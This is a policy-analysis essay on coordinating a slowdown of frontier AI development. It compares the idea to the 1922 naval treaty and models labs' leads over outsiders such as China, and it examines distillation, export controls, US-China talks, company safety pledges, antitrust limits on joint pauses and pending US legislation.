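Japan had two reasons that Germany had lacked. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japanese moderates expected an arms race to burden the economy heavily. The head of the delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, making it less of a threat to Japan. A fixed ratio of three to five could look better than a race against a much richer country.

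Japan also benefited from Article XIX of the treaty, printed on a page held by the National Library of New Zealand. In it, the United States, the British Empire and Japan agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases in specified Pacific territories as they were. A smaller fleet fighting near home can match a larger one that has no strong base nearby, so the limit on bases made Japan's lower rank less dangerous to it without changing the ratio. Japan eventually became dissatisfied with the arrangement, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

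Lab A could offer B a similar concession by accepting a longer delay, but it may not be willing to wait much longer than B. With the payoffs in the prize example and a standard deviation of 4 months, A prefers a joint 4-month delay to a race only if its own delay is less than about 6 days longer than B's. A would accept a longer extra delay to get B's agreement if it feared a disaster more. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 100 instead of zero, it would accept up to 25 extra days, and the full 25 would raise B's chance of finishing first from 23 to 29 percent.

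### How AI differs from battleships

Everyone could see a battleship, and Churchill mentioned that each one affected the budget for three years. Germany also announced its building programme years ahead. But AI labs can build a more capable model in private, and they have no unit like the ton for agreeing on who has how much. Both sides could measure the naval ratio in 1922, whereas A and B would dispute theirs before the delay began.

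The treaty was also slow to take effect. According to the official text, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the countries signed in February 1922 but did not deposit their ratifications until August 1923. Eighteen months was tolerable when ships took years to build, but the lead among AI labs can change several times in that period.

Churchill's premise that everything is relative does not hold for AI, because users also lose something by waiting, as in the hockey comparison. But labs can use a delay to reduce a danger that threatens them both, which gives a follower a reason to wait. Churchill couldn't offer Germany that reason, because a year without new ships would not have made the existing ones safer to own.

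A delay may also change the relative positions of AI labs. Churchill remarked that a naval invention stops being useful once everybody has it. Two fleets that stop building stay the same size even if each learns the other's designs, but a lab that learns its rival's methods during a pause can use them as soon as it resumes work. If B learned enough from A during a 4-month delay to save 2 months of work, A's lead would fall to 1 month, although both had waited equally long. That would make B more willing to accept a delay and A less willing.

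The limits on Pacific bases are the hardest part of the treaty to copy. Distance protected Japan's smaller fleet, but it would do little to protect a country or a company from a rival with more capable AI. The nearest equivalent might be a promise by A not to use its lead against B, for example by breaking into B's computers or cutting its prices to drive B out of business. Japan could have seen a new fortress on an island, but B might not notice an intrusion until the damage was done.

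## What happens when some developers or countries stay outside?

If labs A and B wait equally long, they stay 3 months apart, but a third lab, C, gains on both if it keeps working. C is an *outsider*, a developer or country that the mutual delay does not bind. Suppose C would reach the same capability in month 18, 6 months after A, and A and B each wait 3 months.

| | A finishes | B finishes | C finishes |
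|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody delays | month 12 | month 15 | month 18 |
| A and B delay, C copies nothing | month 15 | month 18 | month 18 |
| A and B delay, and half of the delay reaches C | month 15 | month 18 | month 19.5 |

In the second row, C draws level with B and halves A's lead over C. A and B lose no ground to each other, but both lose ground to C, so the delay again weakens their positions. B was only 3 months ahead of C, so it loses its lead before A does and has more reason to worry about who stays outside.

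The last row applies if C relies on A and B for part of its progress, for example by training on their models' answers or borrowing their methods. When their work comes late, some of C's does too. Let *G* be the group's lead over the outsider in months, *d* the delay, and *s* the share of the delay that reaches the outsider. The group finishes *d* months later and the outsider *sd* months later, so the group keeps a lead of

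*G* + *sd* − *d* = *G* − (1 − *s*)*d*.

The lead runs out when the delay reaches *G*/(1 − *s*). With a 6-month lead, the formula gives:

| Share of the delay that reaches the outsider (*s*) | Lead after a 3-month delay | Lead after a 6-month delay | Delay that uses up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | none | 6 months |
| ¼ | 3.75 months | 1.5 months | 8 months |
| ½ | 4.5 months | 3 months | 12 months |
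| ¾ | 5.25 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The first row of the table shows this case. If the outsider copies any of the leader's work, the leader can delay for longer than its lead before being overtaken.

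*s* can also change. In Gan's two-country scenario, the follower closed its 6-month gap during 12 months of waiting, which implies an *s* of one half. Once the follower had nothing left to copy, the leader lost only 0.13 months for each further month of waiting.

### How far behind is China?

The outsider in most of these arguments is China. The research institute Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests, and finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. If *s* were one half, a 4-month lead would last through 8 months of delay, and a 14-month lead through 28.

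Single comparisons are less certain than the average. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April. That suggests a gap of more than 7 months, but the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure, six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Both figures are for publicly available models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about 2 months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a gap of only 3 to 6 months. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has said 6 to 9 months, and concluded that "every month counts".

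These estimates mostly measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which is slightly different from *G*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Analysts usually report the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one is a forecast, but a lab deciding how long to wait needs the forward-looking one. If the leader was at the follower's level 6 months ago and the follower works half as fast as the leader did, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If copying lets the follower work one and a half times as fast, it needs only 4 months.

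### How much of an American delay would reach China?

The best-documented kind of copying is *distillation*, in which a developer asks one model questions and trains another on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Anthropic found over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of 151 million such exchanges in three months.

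The Institute for Progress, another think tank, has tried to estimate from computing power how much the copying helped, which the number of exchanges doesn't show. According to ChinaTalk, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead if capability keeps growing with computing power as it has in the past. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half, or 6.5 months.

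These figures suggest a rough range for *s* if American development stopped completely. A Chinese lab that gained nothing more from copying would rely on its own computing power and reach the stationary frontier after about 13 months. A lab that kept up its present speed by copying existing models would need only 6.5 months. If the lead is 6.5 months, *s* is one half in the first case and zero in the second.

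The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of computing power. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about 3.25 months. *Why America Wins* puts America's advantage at about five times, though it appears to compare the two countries rather than their top labs. A fivefold advantage would account for about 7.5 months, which is close to the gap that Epoch AI observes, so copying would explain almost none of that gap.

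*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, also gives distillation a smaller role. It argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chinese labs could also pay experts at home for similar data, but they find distillation much cheaper. If so, an American delay would raise their costs more than it slowed them. War on the Rocks says only that it would be complex to work out how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

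However, followers also benefit in ways other than distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. Its examples include published research, stolen secrets, and training data that becomes far cheaper a few months after the leading labs have bought it. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* points out that copying mainly helps a lab catch up, and that the lab needs better methods of its own to have a chance of overtaking. But a lab that has caught up with a waiting leader needs only a small discovery to go ahead.

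To make their models harder to copy, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the models' full reasoning, which is especially useful to copiers. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access through foreign proxies, and customers who use a model to write software can still see each action it takes. Chinese labs seem to have copied coding more than any other skill, and coding matters most for automating AI research.

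Blocking copying lengthens the lead but also makes China less dependent on American progress. By the institute's figures, blocking it completely would eventually raise *G* from 6.5 months to 13 and lower *s* to zero. If *s* is one half today, a 3-month delay would leave a lead of 5 months with copying and 10 without it. A 13-month delay would eliminate the lead either way. Blocking copying would therefore leave a larger lead after any shorter delay, but that lead would take time to grow, and Chinese labs would keep what they had already learned.

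Most Chinese AI companies let anyone download the weights of their best models. An outsider in a third country can therefore start from those models without copying an American one or spending anything on pretraining. Nobody can recall the downloaded weights under a later agreement. An American lab that published its weights before a delay would help every outsider in the same way.

### Holding back releases or holding back research

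The form of the delay also affects the group's lead over outsiders. ChinaTalk contrasts limits on a lab's computing power or research methods with a rule that lets labs keep building but makes them wait longer to release each new model. The next table assumes that the group starts 6 months ahead of the outsider, both on the market and inside its labs, and that a 3-month delay for the group also delays the outsider by half as long.

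| | Lead on the market | Lead inside the labs |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6 months | 6 months |
| The group stops development for 3 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| The group only holds back releases for 3 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |

Holding back releases lengthens the group's internal lead because its labs keep working while the outsider waits for something to copy. ChinaTalk gives an even more favourable example, in which copying is worth about 6 months to Chinese labs and American labs hold their models for 6 months longer. The balance may then hardly change, which amounts to an *s* close to 1. But delaying releases doesn't slow work at the frontier or reduce the dangers inside a lab before release.

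Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead less than they may seem to. If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, American labs that gave up half of theirs would lose 3.25 months of lead once, however long the limit lasted. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, which is all of today's lead, unless Chinese labs also slowed because they had less to copy.

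### Keeping the lead or spending it

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump against any slowdown. Sacks's remark about every month follows the same logic. If finishing first is decisive and *s* is small, a delay gives up an advantage that no amount of safety work can recover.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down considerably without losing its lead, and so could regulate its own companies without waiting for China. Its case is strongest for holding back releases. Amodei has written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination could provide this time without sacrificing America's lead. A 12-month delay by democracies alone would preserve some of a 7-month lead only if *s* were above 0.42, and a 24-month delay only if *s* were above 0.71. Both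 values are possible, but only the first is within the rough range for a complete halt. A two-year delay would probably require a longer lead or China's participation.

Amodei also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. That is true if the advantage depends only on being ahead, but if it depends on the size of the lead, a 2-month lead may be worth much less than a 7-month one.

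Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Let *R* be the lead that a government insists on keeping. It can delay by up to (*G* − *R*)/(1 − *s*). If *R* rises whenever *G* does, a longer lead adds no time for safety. Qian thinks this is happening, because people treat China's other strengths as signs that it is about to catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Chinese researchers aren't returning home in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

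**Export controls.** Amodei wants to lengthen the lead over China first, by denying it advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic likewise argues that tighter export controls, less distillation and faster adoption of AI could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of existing controls. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that these controls make computing about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies.

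Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips, by buying gaming cards that fall just below the legal limits, and above all by renting chips in other countries. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If the United States could cut off all of those chips, China would have only a third of its expected computing power. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would add about 5 months to the American lead. That estimate is close to an upper limit, because chips already in China would stay there and Chinese factories would make more.

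Controls also carry risks. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that American data centres use many Chinese components.

Chip controls also affect what China would accept. Under Amodei's plan, China would agree to a common pace while the United States continued to restrict China's access to chips. China would then be asked to stop competing while it was behind, as Germany was in 1913. The controls could make China more willing to bargain by making a race look hopeless, as America's wealth did for Japan in 1922. But Japan also got limits on American bases, and Amodei's plan includes no comparable concession to China on chips.

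### What Washington and Beijing have said

On September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and urging all parties to work together on AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry dismissed the American claims about distillation as groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

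Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

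The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the purpose of the dialogue on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

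Six days later, Trump's government tightened the chip controls. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting the chips there. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump nevertheless suggested he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

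The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In an interview afterwards, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the two had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes. He also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

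None of these agreements slows development. Amodei ranks possible deals with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would come a common requirement to test models before release, and the hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The understanding on military decisions resembles the easiest kind, because neither country gives up any of its lead by accepting it. Exchanging testing practices could prepare for a shared testing requirement, but each country can learn from the other's tests without delaying any models. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline in his November essay, but he rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

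### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that a pause agreed between the United States and China but not enforced elsewhere would last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence for much longer, potentially for decades.

If the coalition had a 24-month lead over the next country, a 20-year halt would succeed only if *s* were above 0.9, meaning that a non-member developed at less than a tenth of its normal speed. Losing the chance to copy new American and Chinese models would slow a non-member somewhat, but the coalition would have to cause most of the slowdown itself.

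Scher and colleagues would begin with incentives. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and possibly economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country outside still worked towards superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. That wording is broad enough to cover cyberattacks or military force. Scher and colleagues compare such disruption to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

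The chip controls would be powerful at first. If the two countries that lead in AI both refused to sell, a non-member would have few places to buy large numbers of advanced chips. But better methods reduce the number of chips it needs. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year outside the coalition, a country limited to a hundredth of the computing behind today's frontier models could match them after about 4.2 years. Methods would probably improve more slowly while the coalition restricted research, but its members can't easily restrict research in a country that hasn't joined.

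A coalition can credibly threaten force against a small country that has one data centre, but a large country with nuclear weapons could defy the threat. The coalition would have to persuade such a country to join or risk a war. The agreement would therefore depend most on the few countries strong enough to resist pressure and rich enough to build frontier AI.

### New entrants

A delay can also create outsiders, and a long pause encourages new entrants more than pacing does. Suppose a new lab, D, starts from an open-weight model that is behind A by 7 months of A's normal work, and D works half as fast as A normally does. If A races, D falls further behind every month, and investors have little reason to back it. If A stops, D reaches A's present level in 14 months. If A paces at half its normal speed, both labs progress at the same rate and the gap stays the same.

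A pause may also free up the researchers and computing power an entrant needs. Researchers who don't want to wait can leave for a lab that isn't pausing. Computing power is so scarce that others would quickly buy any that a paused lab gave up. Amazon has said that it can't meet its customers' demand for computing this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours.

New companies can advance quickly by copying. War on the Rocks describes Chinese firms, founded in 2023, that used Claude's outputs to build models close to the frontier at a fraction of the usual cost. But those firms were copying from labs that kept advancing. A company that caught up with a group of waiting labs would have no better model to copy and would have to rely on its own research to go further.

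A and B could guard against outsiders by agreeing to resume work when one comes within a set number of months of them. With a 6-month lead over C and an *s* of one half, they could wait 8 months and still be 2 months ahead. That margin would have to allow for any progress C hides. If C's best internal model is 2 months ahead of its public one, A will have no lead left by the time A and B believe they are 2 months ahead and resume.

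## Who can bind all rivals to the same delay?

Lab A will accept a joint delay only if it expects lab B to keep to it. B could promise publicly to wait or sign an agreement with A, or Congress could pass a law that binds both. If B breaks a public promise, it loses only some of its reputation. An agreement can add inspections and penalties, but American antitrust law may forbid it. A law can compel both labs to wait if Congress passes it and an agency can enforce it.

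### Promises with conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous models, used to include a pledge to stop development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Suppose both labs followed a rule like this, and a lead of 2 months counted as significant. A, which is 3 months ahead, would wait for 1 month, and B would never wait. If A were only 1 month ahead, neither lab would wait. The rule therefore requires no delay when rivals are almost level, which is when Roussel and colleagues found the temptation to cut corners strongest.

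Anthropic has since described another condition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an essay in which the company expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A lab that makes this promise doesn't risk waiting alone. But if B makes the same promise, each can wait for the other to begin, so both can keep racing without breaking their promises. They would need to agree on what starts the pause. Anthropic accepts this and says that a credible pause must also specify what ends it and who decides.

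A promise that depends on everyone becomes less reliable as the number of rivals grows. If A is 90 percent sure that each of four rivals will wait, and their decisions are independent, it is only 66 percent sure that all four will. That is too low for the harsher version of the assurance game, where A had to be more than 80 percent sure.

According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This could deter a competitor from releasing such a system, like the threat to race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the competitor would lose more from a less careful OpenAI than it would gain from the release. If a competitor releases one anyway, OpenAI can relax its own requirements, so the least careful lab can lower the standard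 for others.

**Promises that rivals copied.** Amodei's pledge to admit embedded evaluators had no such condition, and Altman matched it. Amodei has a theory of why companies copy one another's good practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but warns that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it helps with recruiting.

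A practice such as admitting evaluators is easier to copy than a delay, because a company can do it and keep developing at full speed. A company that copies a six-week delay may lose six weeks to every rival that doesn't.

In September, Altman was willing to slow down first. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI would do so without waiting for Congress. According to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, Altman said companies needed neither a new law nor relief from antitrust rules, but would need Washington's help to coordinate with other countries. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case before each training run likely to make its models much more capable. The document explains why the run can go ahead and what monitoring it needs.

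By November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were stressing the drawbacks of acting alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost". They added that OpenAI increasingly had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

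If OpenAI pauses for 6 weeks in September and Anthropic pauses for 6 weeks in November, OpenAI's lead could end up the same as if they had paused together. But OpenAI has to go first without knowing that Anthropic will follow, and separate promises don't remove that risk.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They made no promise about their own companies' speed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that this is a request to prepare for coordination, which people could sign without believing that development should slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan put the number of signatories at more than 1,300 and recommend preparations that would do little harm if the risks turned out to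 be overblown.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish *common knowledge* that coordination might be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This can help a lot in the assurance game. If A and B each know that the other's senior researchers want a way to slow down, and each knows that the other knows this, both have more reason to expect the other to wait. It helps much less in the prisoner's dilemma, because B gains by racing even if it is sure that A will wait.

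On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. It applies to more rivals than any company's own policy does. But NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could appoint the auditor and the committee without slowing its development.

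### An agreement among competitors

An interviewer asked Altman in September why he, Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk didn't just meet and reach an agreement. He said he thought they would, according to ynet. What they could lawfully agree to is less clear.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering their justification. An agreement to restrict output is a classic example. Felstead argues that a joint pause has the same form as an output restriction, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. If a court agreed, it would not consider the labs' reasons for pausing.

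The risk depends on how the labs organise the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which has several versions. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until somebody finds a way to control the danger.

| Version | Why rivals might expect compliance | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
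|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | The auditor decides when each lab must stop | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The labs agree with one another to pause | They can check on one another and penalise defection | High, because a court may find the agreement illegal per se |

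Labs that agree to a delay need a way to detect a breach and respond to it. Written rules on inspection and punishment would help, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed, so the agreement that would best sustain a delay is also the one most likely to be illegal. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, each firm watches the other's speed and responds without such rules. Real labs can't see each other's speed well enough to do this without help, and an arrangement to share that information could itself look like part of an agreement.

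If a court applied the rule of reason, the labs could defend their delay on safety grounds, but they might still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the labs.

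Even if every lab delayed equally, customers would have to wait for better models, and antitrust law exists largely to protect customers from this kind of loss. The wait would therefore count against the labs in court, even if they argued that they would keep competing on the price of their existing models.

A lab that expected to win an antitrust suit might still refuse to sign an agreement to pause. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, so if customers proved that a 4-month pause had cost them $1 billion, the labs would owe $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to.

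In September, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that they needed no waiver to talk about it. Koenig (2026) reports a larger request in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, in which AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

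Antitrust officials have mostly been unsympathetic to the AI industry's request for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

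Kanter and Lehane may be right about talks, but that wouldn't settle whether a joint pause is legal. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that this statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter also argued that AI firms don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Each firm may be able to make its own products safe without coordinating, but it can't make its rivals' products safe that way.

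The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a proposed collaboration. Felstead wants the guidance to say when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Such guidance would make federal prosecution less likely, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could block those suits with a statutory exemption. But if the exemption set no terms, the companies would decide how long to withhold their products.

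A government-led process would take that decision away from the companies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the White House was considering an independent regulator for frontier models, with input from industry. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. OpenAI has also favoured review by independent industry organisations over direct government regulation, according to Inc. Russia. Altman said the hard part was finding a way to slow down that didn't let the largest developers use regulation to close the market and didn't look like collusion.

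Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires the pause. Companies that pause because a statute orders them to are not conspiring, so they would need little or no protection from antitrust law.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Amodei wants Congress to make safety compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In June, he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities would have to follow a clear procedure.

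Amodei's five principles would not all affect A and B equally. The waiting period between generations would apply to both labs, but the power to block an unsafe model would delay only the lab that built it. For the fifth principle, pacing the frontier, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. He would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes no values for them himself.

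In their statement of November 30, Altman and Brockman call for developers to establish common standards, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. They present shared standards as a way to keep cautious developers from falling behind, and they ask nothing of Congress. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the statement gives governments no specific role and names neither a body to verify compliance nor a penalty for breaking the rules.

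The standards would have the same weakness as other company promises if they remained optional, but a binding agreement among developers to stop at each threshold would be the kind that Felstead warns about. OpenAI's plan would then need government backing after all, through either an exemption or a law that adopted the standards.

### Existing laws and pending bills

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier safety. Anthropic noted in June that such laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, and argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. A company that has published these descriptions can continue at full speed. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate scaling policy, so the published framework may not be what guides the company. In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act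 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but it sets no waiting period.

The federal government has relied on voluntary review and on emergency action against individual companies. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. In the same month, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then removed the controls at the end of June. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The government can evidently delay a lab quickly, but in June it treated two rivals differently, so neither could count on an equal delay.

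Several bills would create more formal powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three of the bills in the table, and Lau and colleagues describe the Secure AI Development Act in their July roundup.

| Bill | Main power or requirement | Who would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend training, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer that receives the order |
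| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | The operator of the system |
| Secure AI Development Act | Developers would follow a testing framework before release | Each developer, for as long as its tests hold up a release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development would pause until a new federal agency existed | Every developer under American law |

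Only the last of these bills would stop A and B at the same time. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order that stopped A for 4 months would let B finish a month before A, as if A had chosen to wait alone. A lab that feared such an order would have a reason to look less hard for dangers in its own models. The commerce secretary could reduce this problem by also stopping rivals with similar models, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but would have to find that each posed an imminent risk.

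The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), independent auditors would check the largest developers every six months, and companies that failed to comply could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

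Fines of that size would not enforce a delay on the largest labs. A lab that raced for 120 days would owe at most $120 million for one continuing violation, which is less than the roughly $137 million that a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in each day. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine would take almost three-quarters of each day's revenue. A large lab would worry more about having a model blocked. The block would have to cover internal use as well as release, or the lab could still use the model to build the next one.

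In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The roundup does not mention the compulsory wait between generations that Amodei wants.

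The June draft would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how companies build AI. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws. Amodei similarly wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If one state then required a longer test than the others, every lab that wanted to sell there would face the same requirement, wherever it was based.

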